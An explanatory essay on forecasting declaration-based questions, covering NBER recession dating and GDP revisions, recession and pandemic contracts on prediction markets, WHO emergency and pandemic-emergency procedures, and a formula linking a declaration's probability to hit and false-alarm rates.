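A reader of Econbrowser, a blog where the economist Menzie Chinn writes about the US economy, traced the two-quarter rule to a 1974 *New York Times* article by Julius Shiskin, then head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Shiskin listed several rules of thumb for spotting a recession, but most people remember only this one. The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel writes in *What Determines when a Recession is a Recession?* (Belfer Center, 2020) that almost all other advanced economies use it.

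The NBER doesn't use the two-quarter rule because GDP is only one measure of economic activity, it is available only quarterly, and two tiny declines would satisfy the rule. The committee also gives gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up what people and companies earn, the same weight as GDP. In theory the two are equal, but statisticians calculate them from different data and get different results.

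GDP figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that produces them, publishes an advance estimate of each quarter's growth, then a second and a third as more data arrive. It also revises several years of figures every autumn and makes a more thorough revision about every five years. It reports growth at an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow in a year at that quarter's pace.

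The 2001 recession shows how these revisions can affect the rule's result. This table shows whether GDP grew (+) or fell (−) in each quarter of 2001, according to figures available at three different times. The first two rows come from Chinn's account and the last from *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a table in FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Figures | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Two falling quarters in a row? |
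|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | + | + | − | + | No |
| After the 2002 annual revision | − | − | − | + | Yes |
| December 2025 | −1.3% | +2.5% | −1.6% | +1.1% | No |

When the committee announced the recession in November 2001, the published figures showed only one falling quarter. Under the two-quarter rule, the figures available in early 2002 showed no recession, those available later that year showed one, and those available by 2025 again showed none. Frankel points out that nobody disputes the 2001 recession. Under that rule, the expansion that began in 1991 would have lasted 201 months instead of 120.

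### The recession that wasn't, in 2022

On 28 July 2022 the BEA reported that GDP had fallen for a second quarter in a row, at an annual rate of 0.9%. That month Robert Barro, a Harvard economist, made the case for the two-quarter rule in Project Syndicate. He counted ten earlier periods since 1948 in which GDP fell for two or more quarters in a row, and the NBER had eventually declared a recession in every one.

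Barro's count is correct on current figures, but it starts just after 1947, when FRED's table shows GDP falling in the second and third quarters and the NBER found no recession. The rule also misses recessions. The committee's list has twelve since 1948, and in two of them, 1960–61 and 2001, GDP did not fall for two quarters in a row. Still, ten out of ten was a good reason to expect an announcement. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to turn such a record into a probability, adds one success and one failure, which gives 11/12, or about 92%.

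The committee never announced a recession for 2022, and the GDP figures moved in its favour:

| Date of estimate | Q1 2022 | Q2 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | −1.6% | −0.9% |
| September 2022 | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| September 2024 | negative | +0.3% |
| January 2026 | −1.0% | +0.6% |

The September 2022 figures are from BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry, and Corporate Profits (Revised)* (2022). BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) changed the second quarter of 2022 from a fall to a rise, the only change of direction among the 20 quarters from 2019 to 2023. In Econbrowser's *Lessons in Why We Don’t Judge Recessions on the Basis of GDP* (2024), Chinn averaged GDP and GDI and found no falling quarters in 2022. The figures may have changed again in September 2026, when BEA reopened every quarter since the start of 2021 to revision,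 according to its *Information on 2026 Annual Updates to the National, Industry, State, and County*.

Since the revision, the figures no longer show two falling quarters in 2022, so Barro's claim that the rule has had no false positives since 1948 is true again. But the revision didn't help people who used the rule in July 2022, because they had only the figures published by then.

Frankel (2024) writes in *BEA revision confirms no recession in 2022* that the revision "vindicates the NBER, if any vindication was necessary". His better evidence is from 2022 itself, when employers were adding jobs quickly and industrial production was growing. Even the original figures, annual rates of −1.6% and −0.9%, amount to a total fall in GDP of about 0.6% in six months, which might not have met the committee's depth criterion.

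Frankel had defended the committee more broadly in 2020, while accepting that the two-quarter rule is simple and transparent and that the committee is a group of unelected academics using their judgment. He argued that people who complain that the committee is slow and also want it to use the rule are asking for incompatible things, since a reliable GDP figure can take longer than the committee does. When the committee announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier, the published figures still showed higher GDP in the first half of 2008 than at the end of 2007. Under the rule, he wrote, the committee would have had to wait another year and a half for the crucial revision.

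He also described a UK recession in 2011–12 that disappeared when statisticians revised the figures in 2013. Politicians and researchers had cited it in good faith, and their statements turned out to be false. The rule can count one long slump as two recessions if a single quarter in the middle shows slight growth, as happened in Ireland, Finland and Italy after the 2008 financial crisis.

Frankel used to sit on the committee, so he is not neutral. His argument is strong if the aim is a lasting historical record, but Barro's is stronger for someone who needs an answer quickly, as traders usually do.

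### What the contracts say

Kalshi's *Recession this year?* contract used the GDP rule alone, paying out if the BEA reported two consecutive quarters of negative growth in 2024 or 2025. The contract's ticker, or identifying code, contains "NBER", though the NBER had no role in settling it. Traders had put about $2.3 million into the 2025 contract by May 2025. GDP fell in the first quarter of 2025 but grew in the quarters before and after, so the rules imply a No.

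Polymarket's 2026 recession contract resolves Yes if GDP falls for two consecutive quarters between the second quarter of 2025 and the fourth quarter of 2026, according to the text on Struct, a site that tracks trades. It also resolves Yes if, by the time the BEA publishes its advance estimate for the last quarter of 2026, the NBER has announced that a recession occurred in 2025 or 2026. A Yes share cost about 18 cents in June 2026.

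The rules use the latest available estimates, including advance ones. One sentence keeps the market open into 2027 if GDP fell in the third quarter of 2025. The writer almost certainly meant 2026, and the mistake looks like it was left over from the previous year's contract.

Metaculus forecasters can wait years for the committee's decision. The Metaculus question *Will the US enter a recession before the following dates?* (2022) opened in April 2022. By October 2025, only the earliest date, 2023, had resolved, as No. The 2024 and 2025 forecasts were still unresolved, and the scheduled resolution date was January 2027. A long wait makes it much less likely that a late announcement will be missed, but forecasters get their scores years after making their predictions.

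The choice of rule matters most in unusual years. This table applies each rule to three past years, assuming a contract on that calendar year with a deadline at the advance estimate for its last quarter:

| Rule | 2001 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP only, figures as published at the time | No | Yes, 30 July | Yes, 28 July |
| Either GDP or the NBER | Yes, 26 November | Yes, 8 June | Yes, 28 July |
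| NBER announcement only | Yes, 26 November | Yes, 8 June | No |
| GDP only, figures published by December 2025 | No | Yes | No |

In 2022, a contract like Kalshi's or Polymarket's would have paid out on a recession that the committee never recognised, and traders would have kept the money even though later figures no longer showed a recession. A contract based on GDP would have paid nothing in 2001, during a recession that economists now accept.

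### Similar prices for different rules

In 2025 Chinn noticed that recession odds on Kalshi and Polymarket were very similar, although Polymarket's contract for that year could also resolve on an NBER announcement. He wondered in Econbrowser's *"Recession" Odds* whether people trading between the two markets understood the difference.

Traders might have ignored the rules, but similar prices are weak evidence that they did. Anything that made Kalshi's contract resolve Yes would normally do the same for Polymarket's, so Polymarket's price should be higher by the chance that the committee announces a recession by the deadline without two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. That gap should usually be small, because only one of the six recessions the committee has announced since 1978, the one in 2001, lacked two such quarters. Trading costs could also hide the gap. A reader of Chinn's post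 calculated that Kalshi's fees came to about 3.75% when the odds were near even, so a smaller difference would not have been worth trading on.

The gap matters more when output and jobs diverge, because the committee could in theory find a recession that a GDP contract would miss, the reverse of 2022. In the first half of 2026 GDP grew, but not every measure of employment did. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) showed all three main measures rising by early November, though more slowly than output. There was little sign of a recession by late November. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 4.3%, which left an NBER announcement as almost the only way for Polymarket's contract to resolve Yes. In Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026), Chinn still saw the job market and output diverging, and noted that consumer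 spending had been flat for two months.

### Which estimate counts?

A GDP question can resolve without waiting for the committee, but it depends on a published number that may change. The BEA's advance estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, and its figure rose by 0.9 points in a month. Growth in the last quarter of 2025 was revised down, from 0.5% in FRED's July figures to 0.2% in its October ones, after the annual update. The average revision in the BEA's 2024 update was 0.3 points, up or down, and another downward revision of that size would turn 0.2% into a decline. That would not create a recession under the rule, because GDP grew in the quarters before and after, but it would change the answer to a question about whether GDP fell in that quarter.

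A good question therefore specifies which estimate counts. One example is *Between 1 January 2025 and 31 December 2025, will the US experience* (dockterx, 2024), a Good Judgment Open question about two consecutive quarters of negative growth. Its rules used the advance estimate for the last quarter and the third estimate for the others, so later revisions could not change the answer.

Even this careful question mixed two sets of figures. Its background note, written in December 2024, gave the first quarter of 2022 as the last time GDP fell. That was true of the revised figures, but the question would resolve on third estimates, which showed GDP falling in the second quarter as well. The question's rule had therefore been met as recently as 2022, and a forecaster who relied on the note would have underestimated how often the rule produces a Yes.

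### Pressure over the word and the data

Politicians care about the recession label because voters blame governments for recessions. On 21 July 2022, a week before the GDP report, the Biden White House published a memo that quoted the NBER's definition and called the NBER the "official recession scorekeeper". Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen argued that an economy adding nearly 400,000 jobs each month could not be in recession. The administration had an obvious interest in using the committee's definition that month, while its opponents had an interest in using the two-quarter rule.

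The argument spread to Wikipedia, where new users kept adding the two-quarter definition to the recession page without a proper source, and others made edits that suited the administration. Experienced editors restricted changes to the page until 3 August, according to Michigan Public's *What is a recession?* (2022). They settled on wording that called the two-quarter rule a common "practical definition" and noted that definitions vary.

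None of this moved the committee, which had no deadline and no need to respond. Its members are also harder to remove than government officials, since the NBER's president appoints them. But the committee depends on government data. Both of its employment indicators come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and in August 2025 President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after the July jobs report showed weak growth and large downward revisions to earlier months. He accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the report.

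The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto as the new BLS commissioner a year later, on 7 August 2026, by 51 votes to 47. Matsumoto is a career economist who joined the bureau in 2015 and was working at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump chose him. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, wrote that his appointment could ease concerns about trust in the figures. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026), in *美参院确认特朗普BLS新局长 投资者关注数据可靠性*, reported that he promised at his confirmation hearing to protect the bureau's independence. It also described a tight budget, staff shortages and falling response rates to the bureau's surveys.

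Those problems could make the figures less reliable, and revisions larger, without any political interference. The committee has some protection because it can wait for revisions and compare the job figures with income, spending and production data from other sources. A contract that settles on one agency's first estimate has neither safeguard. The dismissal showed that an agency head can be fired after publishing an unwelcome revision, even though revising early figures is routine.

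## When does the WHO declare a health emergency or a pandemic?

Only the WHO Director-General can determine that an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Since 19 September 2025, the Director-General has also been able to determine that a PHEIC is a "pandemic emergency". Before then, the WHO had no legal procedure for declaring a pandemic, although it used the word for influenza in 2009 and COVID-19 in 2020. Unlike a famine classification, neither a PHEIC nor a pandemic emergency depends on a set number of cases or deaths. A forecaster has to predict how one official, advised by a committee, will apply a short definition.

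### How the Director-General decides on a PHEIC

A PHEIC is "an extraordinary event" that poses a health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and could require a coordinated international response. This definition is in the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the latest amendments, including those to Article 12, which sets out the procedure:

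1. A government that detects a worrying event asks whether its health impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, and whether there is a significant risk of international spread or of travel and trade restrictions. If the answer to any two of these four questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours.
2. If the Director-General thinks the event is a PHEIC, he or she consults the government of the affected country.
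3. If they agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee for its views on temporary recommendations, which are advice to governments on measures such as screening travellers. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC.
4. The Director-General makes the final decision.

The Emergency Committee is a group of outside experts whom the Director-General chooses for each event. It cannot declare an emergency or a pandemic. An affected government can argue its case but cannot veto a declaration.

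Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, so the committee usually meets about every three months during a PHEIC. Forecasters can use this schedule to guess when the WHO will next review an emergency, though the Director-General can act between meetings.

The Regulations have no formal level of alert below a PHEIC. Governments negotiating the 2024 amendments considered an "early action alert" for events that fell short of one, but dropped the idea (Berman and Sharma, 2024, *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)*). The WHO can still publish notices and rate an event's risk, as it did for the hantavirus cluster on the Hondius.

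### What counts as a pandemic emergency

The 2024 amendments added a higher level. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC from a communicable disease that meets all four of these conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
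- It requires rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

High risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, so the Director-General can determine a pandemic emergency before there is a pandemic. The amendments don't define "pandemic" separately.

The procedure for declaring a pandemic emergency is the same as for a PHEIC, and as Berman and Sharma point out, the Director-General needs no additional evidence or steps. Article 12 now also requires the Director-General to decide whether each PHEIC is a pandemic emergency. Each new PHEIC should therefore come with an explicit answer, which helps question writers.

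### The influenza pandemic of 2009

WHO Director-General Margaret Chan declared the first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 25 April 2009, over a new H1N1 influenza virus. The first Emergency Committee met by teleconference that day, within 48 hours of her decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*.

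The WHO also had a separate six-phase scale for influenza, which came from its planning guidance, not from the Regulations. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, Chan moved to phase 6 and announced that an influenza pandemic had begun. Phase 6 was the closest the WHO had to a formal pandemic declaration, and it applied only to influenza.

The H1N1 pandemic was milder than many governments had planned for, and critics accused the WHO of changing the definition of a pandemic so that it could declare one. Until early May 2009, a page on the WHO's website had described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", a phrase the WHO then removed. But the definition of phase 6 was based on spread, not severity. It required sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions, and H1N1 met that test. A forecaster who had relied on the web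 page would have expected the WHO to wait for many more deaths.

Critics also suspected that drug companies had influenced the decision. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, and the WHO kept the names of the committee's members secret until August 2010. In June 2010, the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that companies making influenza drugs had paid some of the experts who wrote earlier WHO guidance. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly criticised the WHO's lack of transparency.

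A review committee under the Regulations, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions. But it criticised the secrecy, the handling of conflicts of interest and the WHO's inconsistent descriptions of a pandemic. The WHO appointed the reviewers, but they could examine its internal records, so their finding is better evidence about the decision than the payments alone.

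### What the WHO said on 11 March 2020

By 2020 the WHO had dropped the six phases. In February a spokesman told reporters that the agency had no official category for a pandemic. On 11 March the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the WHO had assessed that "COVID-19 can be characterized as a pandemic". He added that the word didn't change the WHO's assessment of the threat or what countries should do.

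Tedros had taken the legal step 41 days earlier, when he determined that COVID-19 was a PHEIC. In Searle's terms, that determination created a status, while the March statement only asserted a fact. Many people remember 11 March as the day the WHO declared a pandemic, and a resolver would almost certainly have accepted it as one, though a strict reader could have objected that the WHO had no formal pandemic declaration to make.

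### Disputed PHEIC decisions

| Event | First committee meeting | PHEIC determined | Committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | In favour |
| Ebola, West Africa | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | Unanimously in favour |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | Against three times, then in favour |
| COVID-19 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | Divided, then in favour a week later |
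| Mpox | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | Against, then nine against and six in favour |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | In favour, two days after the determination |

Guinea reported the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the committee didn't meet until August, after 1,711 reported cases and 932 deaths. Its members agreed easily, so most of the delay came before they met. A forecaster would have learned more from predicting when the WHO would call a meeting than from predicting the vote.

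Five years later, during the Ebola outbreak in the DRC, the committee repeatedly advised against declaring a PHEIC. By June 2019 Ebola had reached Uganda. The committee acknowledged the international spread and called the outbreak an extraordinary event, but still advised against a PHEIC, partly because it did not think formal recommendations would improve the response. It changed its advice a month later, after a patient tested positive in Goma, a city of two million people near the Rwandan border. By then the outbreak had caused about 2,500 cases.

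The COVID-19 committee had 15 members (Jee, 2020, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*). The chair, Didier Houssin, said they were split almost evenly when they met on 22 and 23 January 2020. Several members thought it was too early for a PHEIC, and the committee complained that the choice was "restrictive and binary". Tedros followed its advice and waited. On 30 January, after more cases in other countries, the committee supported a PHEIC and he declared one. A PHEIC question with a deadline of 25 January would have resolved No, although the virus was already spreading between people.

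Tedros went against his committee only once in these cases, over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. The committee advised against a PHEIC in June 2022. When it met again on 21 July, nine members were against and six in favour. Two days later, there were more than 16,000 reported cases in 75 countries and territories but only five deaths. Tedros decided that the outbreak met all three criteria and declared a PHEIC, so a forecaster who was confident that he would follow the committee's majority would have been wrong.

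### Changing reasons

*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025) analyses 101 Emergency Committee statements from April 2009 to November 2023. The statements covered ten events, seven of which became PHEICs. The other three were Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), yellow fever and a smaller Ebola outbreak in the DRC in 2018.

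Researchers found that WHO emergency committees had applied the criteria for a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) inconsistently. In advising against a PHEIC for MERS, committees cited the lack of sustained spread between people as one reason. Yet at its first meeting, in January 2020, the COVID-19 committee didn't recommend a PHEIC even though it knew the virus was spreading between people. The statement announcing the H1N1 emergency never called the outbreak "extraordinary", but the committee later justified ending the emergency because the outbreak was no longer extraordinary.

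Committees have also used reasons that aren't in the definition. In 2019 the Ebola committee hoped a PHEIC would make the world "take notice", and the COVID-19 committee later argued for keeping the emergency in place to maintain global attention. Forecasters therefore have to consider both whether the outbreak meets the criteria and whether officials think the label would be useful.

The emergency committees' statements have become more informative. They averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards, and the mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria in detail. But it didn't discuss all three in detail when it advised ending the emergency in 2023.

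One researcher coded all the statements by hand, and the team had no access to the committees' private discussions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the apparent inconsistency could come from short statements that left out part of the reasoning. Different diseases also call for different judgements, so two committees can weigh the same fact differently without either being arbitrary. Still, it is hard to explain all the examples in these ways, especially the appeals to global attention.

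The base rate of seven PHEICs in ten events applies only after the WHO has convened a committee, and most outbreaks never reach that stage. In May 2026, for example, the WHO's notices about the hantavirus cluster on the Hondius were not enough to put it in that comparison group.

### Ebola in May 2026

On 17 May 2026 Tedros determined that an Ebola epidemic in the DRC and Uganda was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. The WHO's determination, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), lists eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the DRC's eastern province of Ituri as of 16 May. Uganda had two confirmed cases, including one death, in travellers who had arrived in Kampala from the DRC.

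The WHO had waited for far more cases before declaring emergencies in 2014 and 2019, so a forecaster who used those emergencies to estimate a threshold would have expected a longer wait. Tedros relied heavily on signs from the few known cases that the outbreak was much larger than anyone had detected. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, health workers were dying, and the two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other.

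The first version of the WHO's statement announcing its decision included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the DRC's capital, but the patient tested negative on a second test and the WHO corrected the text the same day. A question about whether Ebola had reached Kinshasa by 17 May could have resolved incorrectly based on the original announcement.

In remarks that the WHO (2026) published on 20 May, Tedros said this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee. He said he had consulted the health ministers of both countries and needed to act urgently.

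The text of Article 12 gives the Director-General a good case for declaring a PHEIC before the committee met. When the affected governments agree that there is a PHEIC, he has to seek the committee's views on temporary recommendations, and he can do that after the declaration. But the same article lists the committee's advice among the things he must consider when determining a PHEIC, so a lawyer could argue that the committee should have met first. The dispute has little practical importance here, because the WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the committee met on 19 May and agreed with him on both labels.

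The new order matters to forecasters. In the earlier cases, a committee meeting gave traders a public warning that a decision might be close. Now the WHO can declare a PHEIC without a meeting first, so a question whose deadline falls before the next meeting is no longer nearly certain to resolve No.

The committee met again on 18 August. Tedros accepted its advice that the epidemic was still a PHEIC and still not a pandemic emergency, according to the WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, but the WHO reported that the committee considered the epidemic's growth in the DRC "of grave concern".

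After the meeting, Tedros issued updated temporary recommendations, according to the WHO. Kenya and Nigeria later reported cases too, but *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), a WHO notice from November, listed no new ones in either country. Tedros kept the PHEIC in place on 18 November, after the committee's third meeting. In its next notice, the WHO (2026) counted 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in the DRC as of 2 December.

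Confirmed cases in the DRC had therefore risen more than a thousandfold since mid-May, but the epidemic was still officially a PHEIC. Whether an epidemic counts as a pandemic emergency depends on how widely it spreads across countries and how much it disrupts them, and most of the growth was inside the DRC. A forecaster who relied on the case count alone would have put the probability of a pandemic emergency too high.

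### Pressure on the decision

Affected countries often fear that an international alert will reduce their trade and travel. David Heymann of Chatham House, a London think tank, told the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022 that some governments avoided reporting infections for this reason under the first version of the Regulations, from 1969. Berman and Sharma think the same fear probably made China hesitate to notify the WHO about COVID-19. They also describe South Africa's losses after it detected the Omicron variant.

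The WHO can advise countries against travel and trade restrictions but can't enforce that advice. It recommended against such restrictions at the start of the COVID-19 emergency, and virtually all countries later used travel measures anyway, according to *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (2023). In May 2026, the Ebola committee advised against denying entry to travellers from the affected countries, but the United States had already banned citizens of the DRC and Uganda from entering.

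These costs have influenced the advice. After the Ebola committee's meeting in June 2019, its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, told reporters that members saw nothing to gain from a PHEIC and potentially a lot to lose. In 2015, the Associated Press obtained emails showing that WHO officials had worried in 2014 that a declaration would anger West African governments and damage their economies. The emails don't prove that these worries delayed the declaration, but they show that officials discussed more than the criteria.

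Critics accused the WHO of alarmism over influenza in 2009 and of acting too slowly over Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020. In May 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said the WHO had been "a little late" to identify the new Ebola outbreak. Tedros responded that the remark might reflect a lack of understanding of the Regulations, under which the WHO supports countries' work but doesn't replace it (Anderson, 2026, Health Policy Watch).

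The outbreak had probably begun a couple of months before the PHEIC, but nobody had identified it because local tests were designed for a different species of Ebola virus, fighting had displaced health workers, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa. Slow detection can delay a declaration even if the Director-General ignores all political pressure.

The WHO also faces financial pressure, since voluntary contributions make up nearly 80% of its budget and the United States had withdrawn from the agency and stopped funding it. Tedros's quick decision in May might reflect the earlier criticism for delay, but one case is not enough to show that the WHO has permanently lowered its threshold.

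### What the 2026 contracts ask

Prediction markets in 2026 offered contracts on a "new pandemic", a "hantavirus pandemic", an "Ebola pandemic" and a hantavirus PHEIC. The PHEIC contract is the easiest to settle, because it names a legal status that the WHO announces in a dated statement. The others depend on what counts as declaring a pandemic. The table shows how likely each contract would be to resolve Yes if the rules of the pandemic contracts required the WHO to "declare" one and didn't define the term:

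| What the WHO does | Hantavirus PHEIC | Hantavirus pandemic | Ebola pandemic | New pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determines a PHEIC over hantavirus, but not a pandemic emergency | Yes | No | No | No |
| Determines a pandemic emergency over hantavirus | Yes | Probably | No | Probably |
| Calls hantavirus a pandemic in a speech, without a determination | No | Probably | No | Probably |
| Keeps Ebola as a PHEIC, as in August 2026 | No | No | No | No |
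| Determines a pandemic emergency over Ebola | No | No | Probably | Probably |

One could reasonably argue that a pandemic emergency shouldn't count as a declared pandemic. The Director-General can determine that there is a pandemic emergency because a disease is at high risk of spreading widely, so the determination doesn't establish that a pandemic exists. A trader holding No shares could cite the definition and say that the WHO had warned of a pandemic but hadn't declared one.

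The argument for Yes is stronger. A pandemic emergency is the only formal act in the Regulations with "pandemic" in its name, and Tedros calls it the "highest classification". News reports would almost certainly describe it as a pandemic declaration. Health Policy Watch treated "pandemic emergency" and "pandemic" as equivalent in May. Its headline said Ebola was not a "global pandemic risk", while the finding it reported was that Ebola was not a pandemic emergency. A resolver who relies on credible reporting would probably also treat the terms as equivalent.

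A speech like the Director-General's on 11 March 2020 would be harder to judge now. The WHO had no formal way to declare a pandemic in 2020, so people accepted his use of the word "pandemic" as the declaration. If a future Director-General called an outbreak a pandemic but declined to determine a pandemic emergency, the two statements would support different answers to a question about whether the WHO had declared a pandemic.

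"New" is also ambiguous because it could refer to the disease or the declaration. Scientists have known about Bundibugyo virus, for example, since 2007. The WHO describes the current cholera pandemic as the seventh, which began in 1961, so another WHO statement about it should not count.

Every pandemic emergency is legally a PHEIC, so a hantavirus pandemic emergency can't be more likely than a hantavirus PHEIC by the same deadline. Prices at the start of June were consistent with this, at 5% on Polymarket for a hantavirus pandemic in 2026 and 7% on Kalshi for a PHEIC. If traders took "pandemic" to mean a pandemic emergency, these prices imply a 71% (5/7) chance that a hantavirus PHEIC would also be a pandemic emergency.

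That is much too high, judging by past experience. The WHO declared eight PHEICs from 2009 to 2024 and called two of those events, influenza and COVID-19, pandemics. Applying that 25% rate to Kalshi's price gives a probability of about 1.8% for a hantavirus pandemic. Some of the gap could come from trading costs, or from traders who expected an informal statement to count. A 5% price also corrects slowly, because anyone betting against the pandemic must tie up 95 cents until the end of the year to earn 5 cents.

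## What does a forecast of a declaration predict?

A forecast on a declaration question combines a prediction about an event with a prediction about the people who label it. Let p be the probability that the event happens, and P(D) the probability that the declaring body issues the label by the deadline. Then:

P(D) = h·p + f·(1 − p)

The hit rate, h, is the chance that the body issues the label by the deadline if the event happens, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it does so if the event doesn't happen. The formula adds the probabilities of the two ways to get a Yes: the event happens and the body issues the label (h·p), or the event doesn't happen and the body issues the label anyway (f·(1 − p)).

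Suppose a forecaster gives a region a 20% chance of famine. She thinks the IPC has a 60% chance of classifying a famine there by the deadline if there is one, and a 2% chance if there isn't. Her forecast of a classification should be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.136, or about 14%. If she later became certain of a famine, she should raise that forecast only to 60%, because the IPC would still have a 40% chance of not classifying it by the deadline.

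When everyone knows that the event has happened, p is 1 and P(D) equals h. Nobody doubted that there was a hantavirus outbreak on the Hondius, so the 1.7% price on 3 June was an estimate only of how likely the WHO was to declare a PHEIC that month.

The hit rate is itself a product:

h = (chance that the body ever issues the label) × (chance that it does so by the deadline, if it ever does)

In August 2025 the Famine Review Committee left North Gaza unclassified because it had too little evidence. A later deadline for a question about North Gaza would have helped only if better evidence arrived. The WHO declared a PHEIC for the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo nine months after its emergency committee first met in October 2018. A question with a deadline at the end of 2018 would have resolved No only because of the delay.

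### A worked example with recessions

One example is the question "Will the NBER announce by 31 December that a recession began this year?" We assume a 24% chance that the economy peaks during the year, spread evenly over the months. The committee's six announcements of peaks since 1980, covered in the section on recessions, came 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12 months after the peak. We assume that each of these lags is equally likely, that the committee eventually recognises every recession, and that it never announces one that didn't happen, so f = 0.

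With a lag of four months, the committee meets the deadline if the peak falls between January and August. Longer lags leave fewer months:

| Lag in months | Peaks announced by 31 December | Number of months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | January to August | 8 |
| 5 | January to July | 7 |
| 6 | January to June | 6 |
| 8 | January to April | 4 |
| 9 | January to March | 3 |
| 12 | None | 0 |

The committee meets the deadline in 28 of the 72 equally likely combinations of six lags and twelve months, or 39% of them. The right forecast is therefore 28/72 × 0.24, or about 9.3%.

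The next table gives the expected Brier scores of five forecasters who answer this question.

| What the forecaster does | Answer | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows whether a recession began, and applies the hit rate | 39% or 0% | 0.057 |
| Multiplies the chance of a recession by the hit rate | 9.3% | 0.085 |
| Always answers No | 0% | 0.093 |
| Gives the chance of a recession | 24% | 0.106 |
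| Knows whether a recession began, and ignores the announcement | 100% or 0% | 0.147 |

The forecaster who answers 24% gives the right probability of a recession, but the question resolves on whether the committee announces one by the deadline. The last forecaster is always right about the economy, but loses a full point whenever a recession begins and the committee hasn't announced it by the deadline. That happens with probability 0.24 × 44/72, or 0.147. She would score better by always answering 0%. If she uses the hit rate, though, her knowledge gives her the best score in the table.

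Six lags are a small sample, and the result depends on how they are distributed. The committee announced three of the six peaks, those of 1980, 2001 and 2020, in the calendar year they occurred, which suggests a hit rate of 50% and a forecast of 12%. All three came in the first quarter, which left the committee the most time to announce them before the year ended. Counting from the first month of the recession instead of the peak shortens every lag by a month and gives a hit rate of 34/72 and a forecast of 11.3%. All these forecasts are about half the chance of a recession or less.

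Moving the deadline changes the forecast more. If the committee had until 30 June of the following year, it would meet the deadline in 61 of the 72 combinations, and the forecast would be about 20%. With another six months, it would meet the deadline in all 72, and the forecast would be 24%.

The forecast also depends on whether the question specifies when the recession began. "Will the NBER announce a recession this year?" could resolve Yes on a recession that began the year before, as when the committee announced in April 1991 that the economy had peaked in July 1990. For a forecaster who doesn't know on 1 January whether a recession began last year, late announcements add up to 14.7 points. That brings the forecast close to 24% again, more than double the probability if the question specified the start date.

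### Working back from a price to the event

People who read a market price often want to know p, the chance of the event itself. Rearranging the formula gives:

p = (P(D) − f)/(h − f)

With a hit rate of 0.6, a false-alarm rate of 0.02 and a price of 0.14, p is 0.12/0.58, or about 0.21. The answer depends heavily on the rates. Here is the chance of the event that a price of 14 cents implies under different assumptions:

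| Hit rate | f = 0 | f = 0.02 | f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 47% | 43% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 21% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 15% | 12% |

If two readers agree on the price and the false-alarm rate but disagree about how quickly an official body works, one could put the chance of the event at 15% and the other at 43%. False alarms matter more at lower prices. With a hit rate of 0.6 and a price of 4 cents, raising the false-alarm rate from 0 to 0.02 cuts the implied chance of the event from 6.7% to 3.4%.

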